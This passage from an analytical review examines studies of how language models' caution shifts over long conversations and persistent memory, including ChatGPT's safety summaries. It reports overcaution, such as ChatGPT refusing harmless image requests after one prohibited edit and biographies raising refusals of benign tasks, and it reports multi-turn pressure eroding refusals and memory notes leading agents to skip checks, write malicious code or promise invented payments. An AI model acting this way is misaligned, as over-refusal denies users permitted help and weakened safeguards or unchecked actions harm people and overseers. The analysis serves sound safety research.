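As the conversations went on, Llama Guard labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe. After depth 30 to 40, around half or more of them were labelled safe, while the assistant's share of safe replies stayed lower and fell further near the end. Salmani and Lewis argue that if each reply depended only on the message just before it, the assistant's share should have recovered. They take the continued decline as a sign that earlier turns also affect the replies.

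This is decent evidence against the explanation that the user simply became more explicit, but much weaker evidence that the history made the models less cautious. A message that asks the assistant to continue may look harmless alone but be a request for more of something harmful. In that case the history matters because it shows what the user is asking for, and the model's refusal threshold need not have moved.

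The averages could also be misleading. Once the assistant has given in, the user has less reason to restate the harmful aim. Unsafe replies would then appear alongside safe-looking user messages, while users would stay explicit in conversations where the assistant was still refusing.

Another possibility is that the simulated user lost its role. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents, mostly a customer and a seller. Depending on the model and setting, an agent began to talk like its partner in 5% to 70% of them. This happened more often to customers than to sellers, typically after seven or more turns. A simulated user that began to talk like a helpful assistant would probably write messages that a classifier calls safe. But those conversations were business transactions, and two Llama models had rates of only about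 10%, so the problem may have been small here.

A better test keeps the last message fixed and changes what came before it. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark about everyday hazards, did this with 60 cases. In one, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres, and an earlier message gives the height of the user's vehicle as either 2.26 or 2.00 metres. The final request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies stay the same. Claude Opus 5.5 went along with the user's plan in 3.3% of trials when the earlier message revealed a risk and 73.3% when it didn't, compared with 17.2% and 85.0% for GPT-6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 also classified the replies, which could have biased the results, but the differences are very large. Earlier messages clearly influence current models, in this case by making them appropriately cautious.

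### The missing comparisons

Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of repetition, conversation length, the user's accumulated messages and the assistant's earlier replies, since all of them grow together. Ending neutral conversations of equal length with the original harmful request would measure the effect of length.

Conversation length probably explains little of the early fall, at least for GPT-OSS-20B. In the test by Fu and colleagues, the model gave safe replies to 99% of harmful requests placed in 64,000 tokens of book text. Here, that rate was down to 46% and 55% by the sixth reply. The comparison is loose because the requests and the scoring differ.

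Researchers could also replay late user messages in a fresh context, rewriting any that don't state the whole request. If the model still gave unsafe replies, the simulated user would have found wording that works without the earlier turns, and the long conversation would only have helped find it. If the model refused, something in the history must matter. Researchers could then use Li and colleagues' neutral-reply test to check whether the model's own earlier replies were responsible.

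The wording of a follow-up can matter more than its position in the conversation. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested 4,000 three-turn conversations about medical self-treatment, and the share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. Among conversations with a safe first reply, the unsafe rate at the second turn ranged from 21.5% to 79.9%, depending on the kind of follow-up question. About a fifth of the conversations with an unsafe second reply had a safe third one. Because the rate varies so much between questions at the same turn, a trend across turns may mostly reflect which questions were asked at each turn.

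Finally, the 101-depth study has no harmless requests and so no false-alarm rate, which means a higher refusal threshold can't be distinguished from a loss of discriminability (d'). If the whole fall from 96% to 30.5% came from the threshold, it would have risen by about 2.2 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 to 0.4 for forged acceptances in 3R-Bench.

### Drift that levels off

The decline in the 101-depth study slows down, but does it stop? Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift in long interactions tends to settle at a stable level. They gave a test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, the same conversation and compared the probabilities that each assigned to the next token. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If D is the divergence at turn t, their equation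 for the next turn is

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here g is the systematic change, η is random variation and δ is the effect of a corrective step such as a reminder. The systematic change is estimated as a straight line, a + bD, where D is the divergence. When b is negative, the bD term pulls the divergence down more strongly as it grows, and it balances the constant a at D = −a/b.

Suppose a is 6, b is −0.3, and there is no noise or reminder. A divergence of 2 becomes 2 + 6 − 0.6 = 7.4 at the next turn, then 11.2, then 13.8. The steps shrink as the divergence approaches 20, where the increase of 6 equals the decrease of 0.3 × 20. A reminder that subtracts 1.5 at every turn would lower this balance point to 15.

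Dongre and colleagues fitted this line to results from an eight-turn writing task, a harmless version of persistent pressure. The model had to keep to a formal format while the user pushed increasingly hard for a casual style. The estimated balance points were 14.8 for Llama 3.1 70B and 20.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, and divergence showed no sign of growing endlessly. Divergence also stayed within a narrow range in simulated customer-service conversations, where the tested models played the customer.

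However, the fitted numbers are weak evidence for a force that pulls drift back. They look more like an absence of drift than like drift under control. For Llama 3.1 70B, b is −1.05 and the line explains 49% of the variance. If a model's divergence from GPT-4.1 only varied randomly around a constant from turn to turn, b would be −1 and the line would explain half of the variance. When b is exactly −1, the current divergence cancels out of the equation, and the next value is a constant plus noise.

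The line for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders has a different problem. Its b is −2.44, so at each turn the distance from the balance point grows to 1.44 times its previous size and switches sides. Taken literally, the equation never settles. Eight turns give only seven turn-to-turn changes, which is very little data for estimating a long-run level.

Dongre and colleagues did not measure refusals, so their result doesn't contradict the decline in safe replies. Because both models read the same history, persistent pressure could make them less cautious to the same degree, and the divergence between them could then stay flat.

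Their equation is still useful for thinking about the 101-depth study. Suppose that safe and unsafe replies form a two-state chain, like the refusals in *Old Habits Die Hard*, with a 15.4% chance of an unsafe reply after a safe one and a 6.6% chance of a safe reply after an unsafe one. The share of safe replies, S, then follows the same kind of equation:

S(t+1) = S(t) + 6.6 − 0.22 × S(t)

S starts at 96%, falls to 81% at the second reply, 49% at the sixth and 31% at the twentieth, and settles at 30%. These values nearly match the observed averages of 49% and 30.5%, although in this version the fiftieth follow-up is no more effective than the first.

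The match proves little, because a curve with three adjustable quantities can pass through almost any three points. The curve also wouldn't produce the further fall that Salmani and Lewis report near the end. But the example shows that even a decline this long doesn't require models to grow steadily less cautious. Counting how often safe replies turned into unsafe ones at each depth in the 15,000 sampled conversations could settle whether they do.

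### Models that withdraw

In other long conversations, models hold back more over time. Judd, Vaz and colleagues, in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, studied how OLMo-2-32B, an open-source model, responds as a user discloses more risk factors for suicide. In July 2025, 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients over seven turns. Each turn introduced one new risk factor, such as hopelessness or an earlier hospitalization, in an order that varied among the five clients. The participants put each disclosure into their own words and recorded whether each of the 829 replies acknowledged the risk, showed empathy, pointed to help or invited the user to keep talking.

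Only 14% of the replies invited the user to continue, and these invitations became rarer as users disclosed more. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated probability of an invitation was 0.8% at the seventh turn, about 16% of what it was at the first. But the odds that the model acknowledged the risk rose by 62% roughly every two turns. Almost all replies expressed empathy throughout the conversation.

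The model therefore became more explicit about the danger and less likely to keep the conversation open. This resembles sensitization but isn't a rise in refusals. Judd and colleagues consider it a hazard. Clinical guidance favours continued direct conversation, and a person in distress may feel rejected if the model withdraws.

The cause is uncertain because the number of disclosures rose with the length of the conversation. A seven-turn conversation about something neutral would show whether OLMo-2 stops inviting replies as any chat goes on. The study also covers only one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders, and only one person rated each reply.

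Some newer models withdraw in a different situation, when a user becomes abusive while asking for help with a harmless task. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 384 five-turn conversations with eight models, in which the user moved from a polite request to sustained abuse. No model ended a conversation outright in the first three turns, but models did so in four conversations at the fourth turn and in 62 at the fifth. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 24 of the 62 and GPT-5.6 Sol for 15, while four models never ended a conversation.

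Counting only the conversations a model ended outright would miss much of the change. Claude Fable 5 never ended one, but in 42 of its 48 conversations it stepped back at the last turn while offering to help later, and it did some work on the task in only seven.

The abuse grew worse at every turn, so the late withdrawals may be a response to the last message rather than to the buildup of earlier ones. Guey and colleagues also ran a smaller set of conversations in which the user stayed frustrated but never insulted the model. The models ended 1 of these 64 conversations, compared with 11 of 96 conversations with escalating abuse on the same tasks. The wording differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that repeated frustration by itself rarely makes a model leave.

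### Changes in tone during a coding session

Some changes depend more on a conversation's content than on its length. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied a 9,643-turn session with Claude Code, a programming agent, at 12 points. They asked each copy questions about the model itself, such as its favourite programming language, then discarded the copy so the questions couldn't affect later measurements. A judge model scored the answers from 0, for an unqualified personal preference, to 3, for the usual disclaimer that an assistant has no preferences. As a control, the models answered the same questions after meaningless filler text of equal length.

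Across 23 models, the difference between the two scores ranged from −0.15 to +1.00, where a positive number means a less assistant-like answer after the coding session. The difference was at least 0.30 for 17 of the models. The comparison with filler rules out length alone as the cause, but it doesn't test whether any coherent conversation would have had a similar effect.

The timing is evidence against a slow build-up. Ding and colleagues measured four Claude models at eight points in the first 1,500 turns. Sonnet 4.5 had a difference of 0.68 at the first turn and 0.84 at turn 1,500. Haiku 4.5 had reached 0.64 by turn 5, and Sonnet 4.6 had reached 0.68 by turn 25. Opus 4.1 showed no clear shift at any point. Compaction, in which the agent replaces older parts of the session with a summary, didn't reliably undo the change.

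These measurements concern tone, and Ding and colleagues warn against using them to rank models by safety. They also say that the text the models read was about 30,000 characters long, which suggests that a measurement at turn 8,800 tests a short stretch of the session rather than the whole session up to that point.

A reminder of about 80 tokens brought nearly all the models back to the usual tone, and in Sonnet 4.5 the effect was still complete 20 turns later. The reminder also raised the scores of models that hadn't drifted, so it probably works by telling the model how to answer. Dongre and colleagues found smaller benefits. Reminders lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% in their customer-service conversations, but in the writing task the estimated balance point for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

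Repeating a safety reminder may add little if the first one lasts. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared periodic grounding prompts with a single safety instruction and with no intervention. They ran 27 conversations of 12 turns each with nine simulated users, and scored how strongly the model endorsed unsupported beliefs, from −1 to 4. Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points relative to no intervention (interval 0.32 to 0.73). It differed from the single instruction by only 0.03 points (interval 0.20 lower to 0.18 higher).

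The pilot had only nine simulated users, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for repetition. The judges were language models. The researchers removed the intervention prompts before scoring, but a classifier could still identify the condition from the assistant's style 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. The judges also gave each conversation a single score, so the pilot can't show whether the model endorsed more unsupported beliefs at the twelfth turn than at the first.

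## ChatGPT carrying caution forward: blocked images and safety summaries

The safety reminders in these studies are text inside a single conversation. A company can also build caution into the product around a model, so that a worrying request affects how the product handles later ones. In November 2025, ChatGPT refused almost every harmless image request in conversations that had begun with a prohibited photo edit. OpenAI probably didn't intend these refusals. In May 2026, it announced a deliberate feature in which ChatGPT would use short notes about earlier signs of danger to respond more carefully in later conversations.

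### Harmless images after a refused photo edit

DeVilling (2026), in *The Violation State*, ran 40 conversations by hand in ChatGPT's web interface on 14 November 2025, when it used GPT-5.1. Thirty began with a watermarked photo from a property listing and a request to remove the text on it. After ChatGPT refused, DeVilling asked for a new picture of the room that didn't copy the photo, because ChatGPT sometimes offered to make such a picture and then refused. ChatGPT refused this second request too. DeVilling's summary attributes the effect to a single refusal, but each of these 30 conversations contained two.

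DeVilling then made the same five requests each time: images of a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup, followed by a short program to calculate mortgage payments. Ten control conversations contained only these five requests.

ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 image requests (96.7%) that came after the photo and none of the 40 in the control conversations. It wrote the program every time. The four images it made after the photo came from four different conversations, and it refused all the other image requests in those conversations. The difference is too large to explain by chance, even if we count each conversation only once.

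The effect showed no sign of fading within ten minutes. ChatGPT refused 97.5% of image requests in the first two minutes, 98.1% between two and five minutes, and 96.4% after that. These figures add up to 117 refusals instead of 116, and they cover all 120 requests even though DeVilling did not systematically record times in the first 20 conversations. But the refusal rate can't have fallen greatly, because even if all four successes had come after five minutes, ChatGPT would have refused 24 of the 28 requests in that period. Temporary usage limits interrupted 16 conversations, and after they cleared, ChatGPT still refused 47 of 48 images.

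### A session flag or a moved threshold

If a lower refusal threshold caused these refusals, the threshold must have fallen a long way. Even if the true refusal rate in the control conversations was 8.8%, the top of its 95% interval, a rise to 96.7% would be a shift of about 3.2 standard deviations. In 3R-Bench, the shift after two forged refusals was 0.49 standard deviations.

A threshold shift should also affect the most suspicious requests first. The kitchen and the bedroom resemble the room in the photo, yet ChatGPT made one image of each and refused the coffee cup all 30 times. With only four successes, these differences could be chance, but they don't suggest that similarity to the photo mattered. A mortgage calculator also doesn't look much more innocent than a coffee cup, so general caution would be unlikely to block nearly all images and leave text alone. However, one simple programming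 task is weak evidence about text requests.

A session flag fits the pattern better. The product would record that someone had attempted something prohibited, then block images until the conversation ended, whatever the user asked for. DeVilling also considers whether a filter reads the whole conversation and mistakes each new request for part of the prohibited edit. The four successes somewhat favour the filter explanation, because a simple flag should have blocked every image.

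DeVilling treats the fact that the refusals didn't ease with time as evidence for a flag, but a filter that reads the whole conversation would produce the same result, because the photo and the refusals stay in the context however many minutes pass. Claude's provider blocks can recur for the same reason.

In 13 of the 30 conversations, ChatGPT's replies attributed the refusals to the earlier requests. This is weak evidence about the mechanism, because the model could have inferred this explanation from the conversation without access to the filter.

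Outsiders can't settle the question because the only remedy DeVilling found, starting a new conversation, removes both the context and any flag. To separate their effects, someone would have to delete the photo and the refusals from the context while leaving any flag in place. OpenAI could do this, or check how the product works.

The control conversations had no uploaded image, so the comparison doesn't show whether the prohibited request mattered or whether a watermarked photo was enough by itself. Conversations that began with the same photo and a harmless question about it, or with a refused request and no photo, would help separate the two explanations. The study relied on one tester, one photo, one day and one interface. ChatGPT has since moved to newer models, so the effect may no longer occur.

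DeVilling concludes that nothing carried over between conversations, because ChatGPT behaved the same way at the start of each one. But the 30 test conversations began with a request that ChatGPT refused anyway, so they could not have revealed extra caution. Only the control conversations could have, and only if they came after some of the test conversations.

### OpenAI's statements about long conversations

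OpenAI had already acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can also weaken in long conversations. *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), published after cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, says that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long interactions. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later.

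This confirms that the decline seen in experiments also occurs in a widely used product. But OpenAI gave no failure rate and no evidence on whether the length, repetition or content of the conversation caused the decline.

In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was testing a system that temporarily moves sensitive conversations to a more careful model (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). This early system chose the model separately for each message, so it did not carry caution forward.

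A month later, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in a new set of long conversations. OpenAI based the conversations on real-world scenarios and chose ones likely to cause failures, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

It also can't show whether length still weakens the safeguards. The accompanying *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) from OpenAI has no table for long conversations, but it reports that the updated model scored 0.890 on difficult requests for self-harm instructions and 0.933 on difficult prompts about self-harm intent. A higher score in long conversations than on these sets doesn't necessarily mean that a model becomes safer with length, because the long-conversation tests use different cases.

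### Notes that outlast a conversation

A model can be reliable within one conversation and still miss warning signs from another. OpenAI argued in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that a message may seem harmless alone while a pattern across several conversations suggests danger. For example, someone might describe wanting to hurt a former colleague, then ask in a new chat a few days later how to find a person's home address.

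ChatGPT can carry caution forward through safety summaries, which OpenAI described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes about earlier events that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. ChatGPT uses these notes only when relevant to a serious safety concern. It may then try to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest a safer alternative.

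The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to other people, and OpenAI may later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI keeps the summaries for "a limited time" but does not specify how long. Mental health experts advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider it.

Safety summaries are separate from ChatGPT's personalization memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that users can review, correct and delete remembered information, but turning memory off doesn't stop ChatGPT from using information for safety. Safety uses also continue in temporary chats, including those set to ignore memory, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Neither help page describes a way to read or correct a safety summary.

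So even a new chat with memory off may not give researchers a clean baseline for direct requests about self-harm or violence.

A session flag can block a request without involving the model, whereas a safety summary gives the model information to weigh against the current request. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use this information more carefully. If the system works as intended, a user with a summary should still get an ordinary answer to an unrelated question.

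### What the reported gains measure

OpenAI reports these improvements in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

The percentages are difficult to interpret because OpenAI doesn't state the rates before and after the update. Suppose ChatGPT gave the intended response in 90% of cases in the single-conversation self-harm test after the update. If it improved by 50%, the old rate could have been 60% (a relative increase), 40% (an increase in percentage points) or 80% (half as many failures). Unless the figure refers to failures, ChatGPT gave the intended response in at most two thirds of these cases before the update, because the new rate can't exceed 100%.

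The intended response isn't always a refusal, so these numbers don't measure a change in the refusal rate. OpenAI designed the conversations to imitate high-risk situations, so a model that became more careful with everyone would also improve on them. The results also don't isolate the effect of the summaries, because OpenAI changed the model's training and policies too.

OpenAI says that in ordinary conversations, replies with and without safety summaries were "broadly comparable" and users had no meaningful preference between them. This is some reassurance for most users, but over-refusal is most likely to affect people who have a summary about a past crisis and now ask something harmless on a related subject. A test on everyday chats would contain few such requests, and a preference test doesn't count refusals.

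Errors in the safety summaries may also cause over-refusal. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If the scale starts at 1, an average of 4.34 could mean that about two thirds of the scores were 4 and the rest were 5, or that about one in six was 1 and the rest were 5. The difference matters because a summary that omits a minor detail may do no harm, but one that attributes a fictional character's threats to the user could affect several later conversations.

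OpenAI's later scores come from a separate set of difficult self-harm prompts. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.844 in its original version, 0.875 after a May 2026 update and 0.937 after a June update. Two GPT-5.6 models scored about 0.93 in August. GPT-5.5 Instant has clearly improved on these prompts, but the scores don't show how it treats people with a worrying history when they ask harmless questions.

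### Stricter rules since October 2026

OpenAI also announced on 30 October 2026 that if recent chats contain warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will share less information that someone could misuse, as Bot Mutiny reported in *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI has not defined these warning signs. It is also working to apply the stricter limits to users it believes are under 18, even if their chats contain no such signs, so a more cautious answer on a young person's account may have nothing to do with earlier requests.

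*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. The safeguards were due to begin rolling out within weeks.

Pausing an account after several ended chats makes the response depend on how many chats have ended. This resembles sensitization to repetition more than the two-state chain in *Old Habits Die Hard* does, since only the latest reply matters in that chain. But a company's rule produces this change, and the model's own refusal threshold could stay the same.

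### How long caution should last

Carrying caution forward can prevent harm when a later request looks innocent, but it also carries false alarms forward. False alarms are hard to avoid because real danger is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 1,500 per million users. A hypothetical detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

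If a false alarm makes the model cautious for one message, the user gets one overly careful reply. If the caution lasts for weeks, it can affect every related request in that time. Even after a correct alarm, the caution should eventually expire, because the person may become less likely to want something harmful.

The rule for the best threshold can show how much this matters. Suppose that d' is 2.5 and that answering a harmful request is 25 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If 1% of a user's ambiguous requests are harmful, the best criterion (c) is 0.55. If the user reveals a violent plan and the share rises to 20%, the best criterion falls to −0.73. For every 1,000 requests, the two settings would give these results:

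| Share of requests that are harmful | Criterion | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.55 | 48 | 29 |
| 20% | −0.73 | 5 | 242 |
| 1% | 0.55 | 2 | 36 |
| 1% | −0.73 | Fewer than 1 | 300 |

While the danger lasts, the cautious setting prevents 43 harmful answers and adds 213 refusals, which is well worth it if one harmful answer counts as much as 25 extra refusals. If the danger passes and the setting stays on, it prevents about 2 harmful answers and adds 264 refusals. The length of the "limited time" for which OpenAI uses a summary is therefore one of the most important facts about the feature, and OpenAI hasn't published it.

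The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the model does in response. Adding a crisis hotline number to an otherwise helpful answer does little harm. In DeVilling's conversations, ChatGPT refused nearly all image requests, even for coffee cups and abstract patterns, because of an earlier, unrelated request. Too much caution can itself be dangerous when the subject is suicide, which is why Judd and colleagues considered OLMo-2's withdrawal a hazard.

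The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, provides some independent evidence of missed danger. It covered more than 4,000 prompts. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert reached the parent. This tested parental alerts rather than safety summaries, but it shows that a product can miss even explicit signs.

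Nobody outside OpenAI has published a comparable test of whether ChatGPT refuses too many requests from people with a safety summary. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. But it hasn't committed to publishing how many chats ChatGPT ends or how often its age predictions are wrong, as Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. To judge whether the summaries balance caution and helpfulness well, outsiders would need to know what share of harmless requests on the same sensitive subjects ChatGPT refuses with a summary and without one.

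## Assistants and agents with persistent memory

OpenAI designed safety summaries to carry caution from one conversation to the next. Most persistent memory records more ordinary facts, such as that a user is vegetarian or how a company tests its software, but these can also make a model more or less likely to refuse. Experiments so far have mostly varied what a model remembers, not how often one kind of request has come up.

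### From an old conversation to a new one

To create memories, ChatGPT may extract facts about the user at each turn, and Claude may do so at the end of each session, according to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Other systems save whole transcripts, and some agents write their own notes in files. Many systems then condense these records into summaries. When a new conversation begins, the system loads either everything or a few items, usually recent ones or ones that resemble the request. It places them in the context, often in the system prompt, before the model reads the user's message.

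Information can change or disappear at each of these steps. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, a simulated user told it to stop asking, and the agent later wrote a note about the session. Of 599 such notes, 93% were broader than the instruction. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user doesn't want to confirm actions such as deletions. With notes like this, Sonnet 4.6 skipped a necessary check in 66% to 81% of simulated high-stakes tasks, compared with less than 1% without memory.

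Summaries can add claims that nobody made. In an example from *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an AI office assistant read that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. It stored these amounts as a range for European staff, then promised a third employee £20,000. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a memory can drift further from the original each time it is summarized.

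A stored refusal or permission may also have no effect because retrieval leaves it out. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four kinds of memory store on users' preferences about when an agent should interrupt them. All four contained the user's objection, but the agent received it only from the plain file.

When a saved note does affect what a model refuses, the user may not know why. In a long chat, a user can scroll up to the reply that set a precedent, but a note from last month may be in a system prompt that the user never sees, recorded without the request and the reasons behind it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that memory can become "silently authoritative" in this way. Opening a new chat would not remove such a note.

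Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* that answering a harmful request could set a precedent that reinforces itself. The assistant would store the exchange and retrieve it when a similar request arrived, which would make it more likely to answer again. It would then store that answer too. They did not test whether this happens.

### A coding agent that refused less after ordinary work

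In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent that ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model. The agent worked through a public set of software-repair problems for three rounds and summarized strategies from its attempts. The researchers gave it 160 requests for malicious code, first without memory and then with these strategies in its context.

Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Shao and colleagues call the drop in refusals a 45% reduction, which is correct both in percentage points (45.0) and relative to the starting rate (45.3%).

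Refusals fell by 72, from 159 to 87, while successful attacks rose by 32, from 1 to 33. The agent neither refused nor successfully carried out the other 40 requests, so more than half of the lost refusals did not become successful attacks.

This isn't desensitization as defined here, because the agent's memory came from repairing software and contained no harmful requests. Something in it still made the model refuse harmful requests less often. The strategies may have led the model to treat every prompt as an engineering problem, or the extra text may have distracted it. The test didn't control for the length of the added text and included no harmless requests, so it can't separate these explanations or show whether the refusal threshold moved.

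Shao and colleagues suggest that agents rely too heavily on past experience and repeat what succeeded before. A second experiment supports this more directly, using 40 cases the researchers wrote in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent received a new request along with a memory of past actions and the feedback on them. In one medical case, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a person who had been shot. None of the seven models acted unsafely without memory, but with memory they did so in 71.8% of cases on average. This rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the histories to make a shortcut look successful.

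They also let a simulated service agent build up its own memory over 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then abruptly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then associated refunds with good ratings. Ten requests are too few to establish the cause, but the timing suggests that one rewarded acceptance can change behaviour more than a long series of uneventful ones.

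Copying past success explains the refunds better than it explains the coding agent's lost refusals, because the coding agent had never been rewarded for writing malicious code when it repaired software. Shao and colleagues tried to fix both problems by telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering 20 of the 72 lost refusals. Unsafe actions in the other cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

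### Personal memories that make a harmful request look legitimate

Guo and colleagues studied memories of a user's life instead of memories of past tasks. Their benchmark, PS-Bench, gives an assistant the conversation history of one of ten fictional users, with ordinary details about hobbies, work and plans. It then makes 750 harmful requests in eight categories, including hate speech, self-harm and financial crime. The researchers combined five models with five memory systems, each retrieving three memories per request. The baseline used the same instructions with no information about the user. An automatic classifier judged whether each reply was harmful and agreed with human raters on 96.3% of 160 replies.

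| Model | Harmful replies without memory | With memory, average of five systems | Range across systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 27.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 28.3% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 22.4% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 18.1% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 27.2% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

Guo and colleagues report that memory raised the rate of harmful replies in all 25 combinations, by 3.7 to 21.9 percentage points, or 15.8% to 243.7% in relative terms. The consistency of the increase is more informative than the exact rates, because some of the models are old and some of the requests are mild, such as how to get someone fired.

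Guo and colleagues call the effect intent legitimation, meaning that harmless facts about a user make a harmful request look justified. To test this, they added conversations about a single theme, such as depression, illness or money troubles. Harmful replies increased mainly when the theme matched the subject of the request, and otherwise stayed about the same or fell. They conclude that the increase depends on this match rather than on the amount of memory.

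But the number of retrieved memories also seems to matter. For GPT-4o-mini with one of the systems, the share of harmful replies rose steadily from 25.1% with one memory to 31.2% with ten, and another system showed a similar rise. Retrieving more memories may make it more likely that one of them fits the request, which would reconcile this result with the earlier one. The additional text could also have contributed.

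The internal evidence comes from Qwen3-8B, where the researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated plainly harmful requests from ordinary ones. The test requests lay near the harmful end without memory, and adding memory moved them towards the harmless end. This suggests that memory made the model represent the requests as less harmful, rather than raising its threshold for refusal. Refusal rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. But adding any harmless text could cause a similar shift. Repeating the measurement with unrelated memories would show how much of the shift depends on what the memories contain.

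Guo and colleagues also tested a remedy on GPT-4o-mini. Before replying, the assistant looks for memories that might make the request seem legitimate, then adds a short reminder not to use personal information to justify unsafe help. Harmful replies fell from 28.7% to 19.6% with one memory system, from 28.5% to 19.4% with another and from 29.7% to 24.1% with a third.

Two of these rates are below the 23.1% that GPT-4o-mini produced with no memory. The reminder therefore did more than undo the effect of memory, and it might have lowered harmful replies even without any memories. It also instructs the model to refuse across broad categories, including expressions of distress, so it could increase over-refusal. PS-Bench can't measure this because it has no harmless versions of its requests. On questions that required remembering the user, accuracy barely changed for two of the systems. For the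 third, it fell from 30.0 on a 100-point scale to either 24.4 or 21.2, as the paper gives both figures.

### A disclosure that increases refusals

Personal information can also make a model more cautious. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave agents 176 harmful tasks from AgentHarm and their harmless counterparts. Each task came with no information about the user, with a short biography, or with the same biography plus a sentence disclosing the user's mental health condition. The biography described an ordinary office job and an interest in reading, films and travel.

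Because the study includes both kinds of task, its refusal rates can be used to estimate discriminability (d') and the criterion (c):

| Model | Information about the user | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 94.3% | 27.8% | 2.17 | −0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Biography | 94.9% | 38.1% | 1.94 | −0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Biography and condition | 95.5% | 46.0% | 1.80 | −0.80 |
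| Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | 88.6% | 19.3% | 2.07 | −0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Biography | 90.3% | 27.8% | 1.89 | −0.36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Biography and condition | 92.0% | 32.4% | 1.86 | −0.47 |

Both models refused on less evidence of harm when they knew more about the user. With the biography and disclosure together, Opus 4.5 refused 2 more harmful tasks and 32 more harmless ones. It also seems to have become worse at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones, but that estimate is fragile. If only its threshold for refusing had changed, Opus would have refused about five more harmful tasks than it did.

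In both models, the biography alone accounted for more than half of the added refusals of harmless tasks. Someone who compared only the first and last conditions would wrongly attribute the whole change to the disclosure. The disclosure's additional effect was usually modest and not always statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a smaller test, disclosing a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect.

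Yildirim considers several explanations, but the results don't show which is correct. A model may treat the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability, a separate safety filter may react to the words, or the added text may make the task less prominent. The disclosure was part of the user's message, not a note retrieved from an earlier conversation, so the study tests only how a model uses such information once it is in the context.

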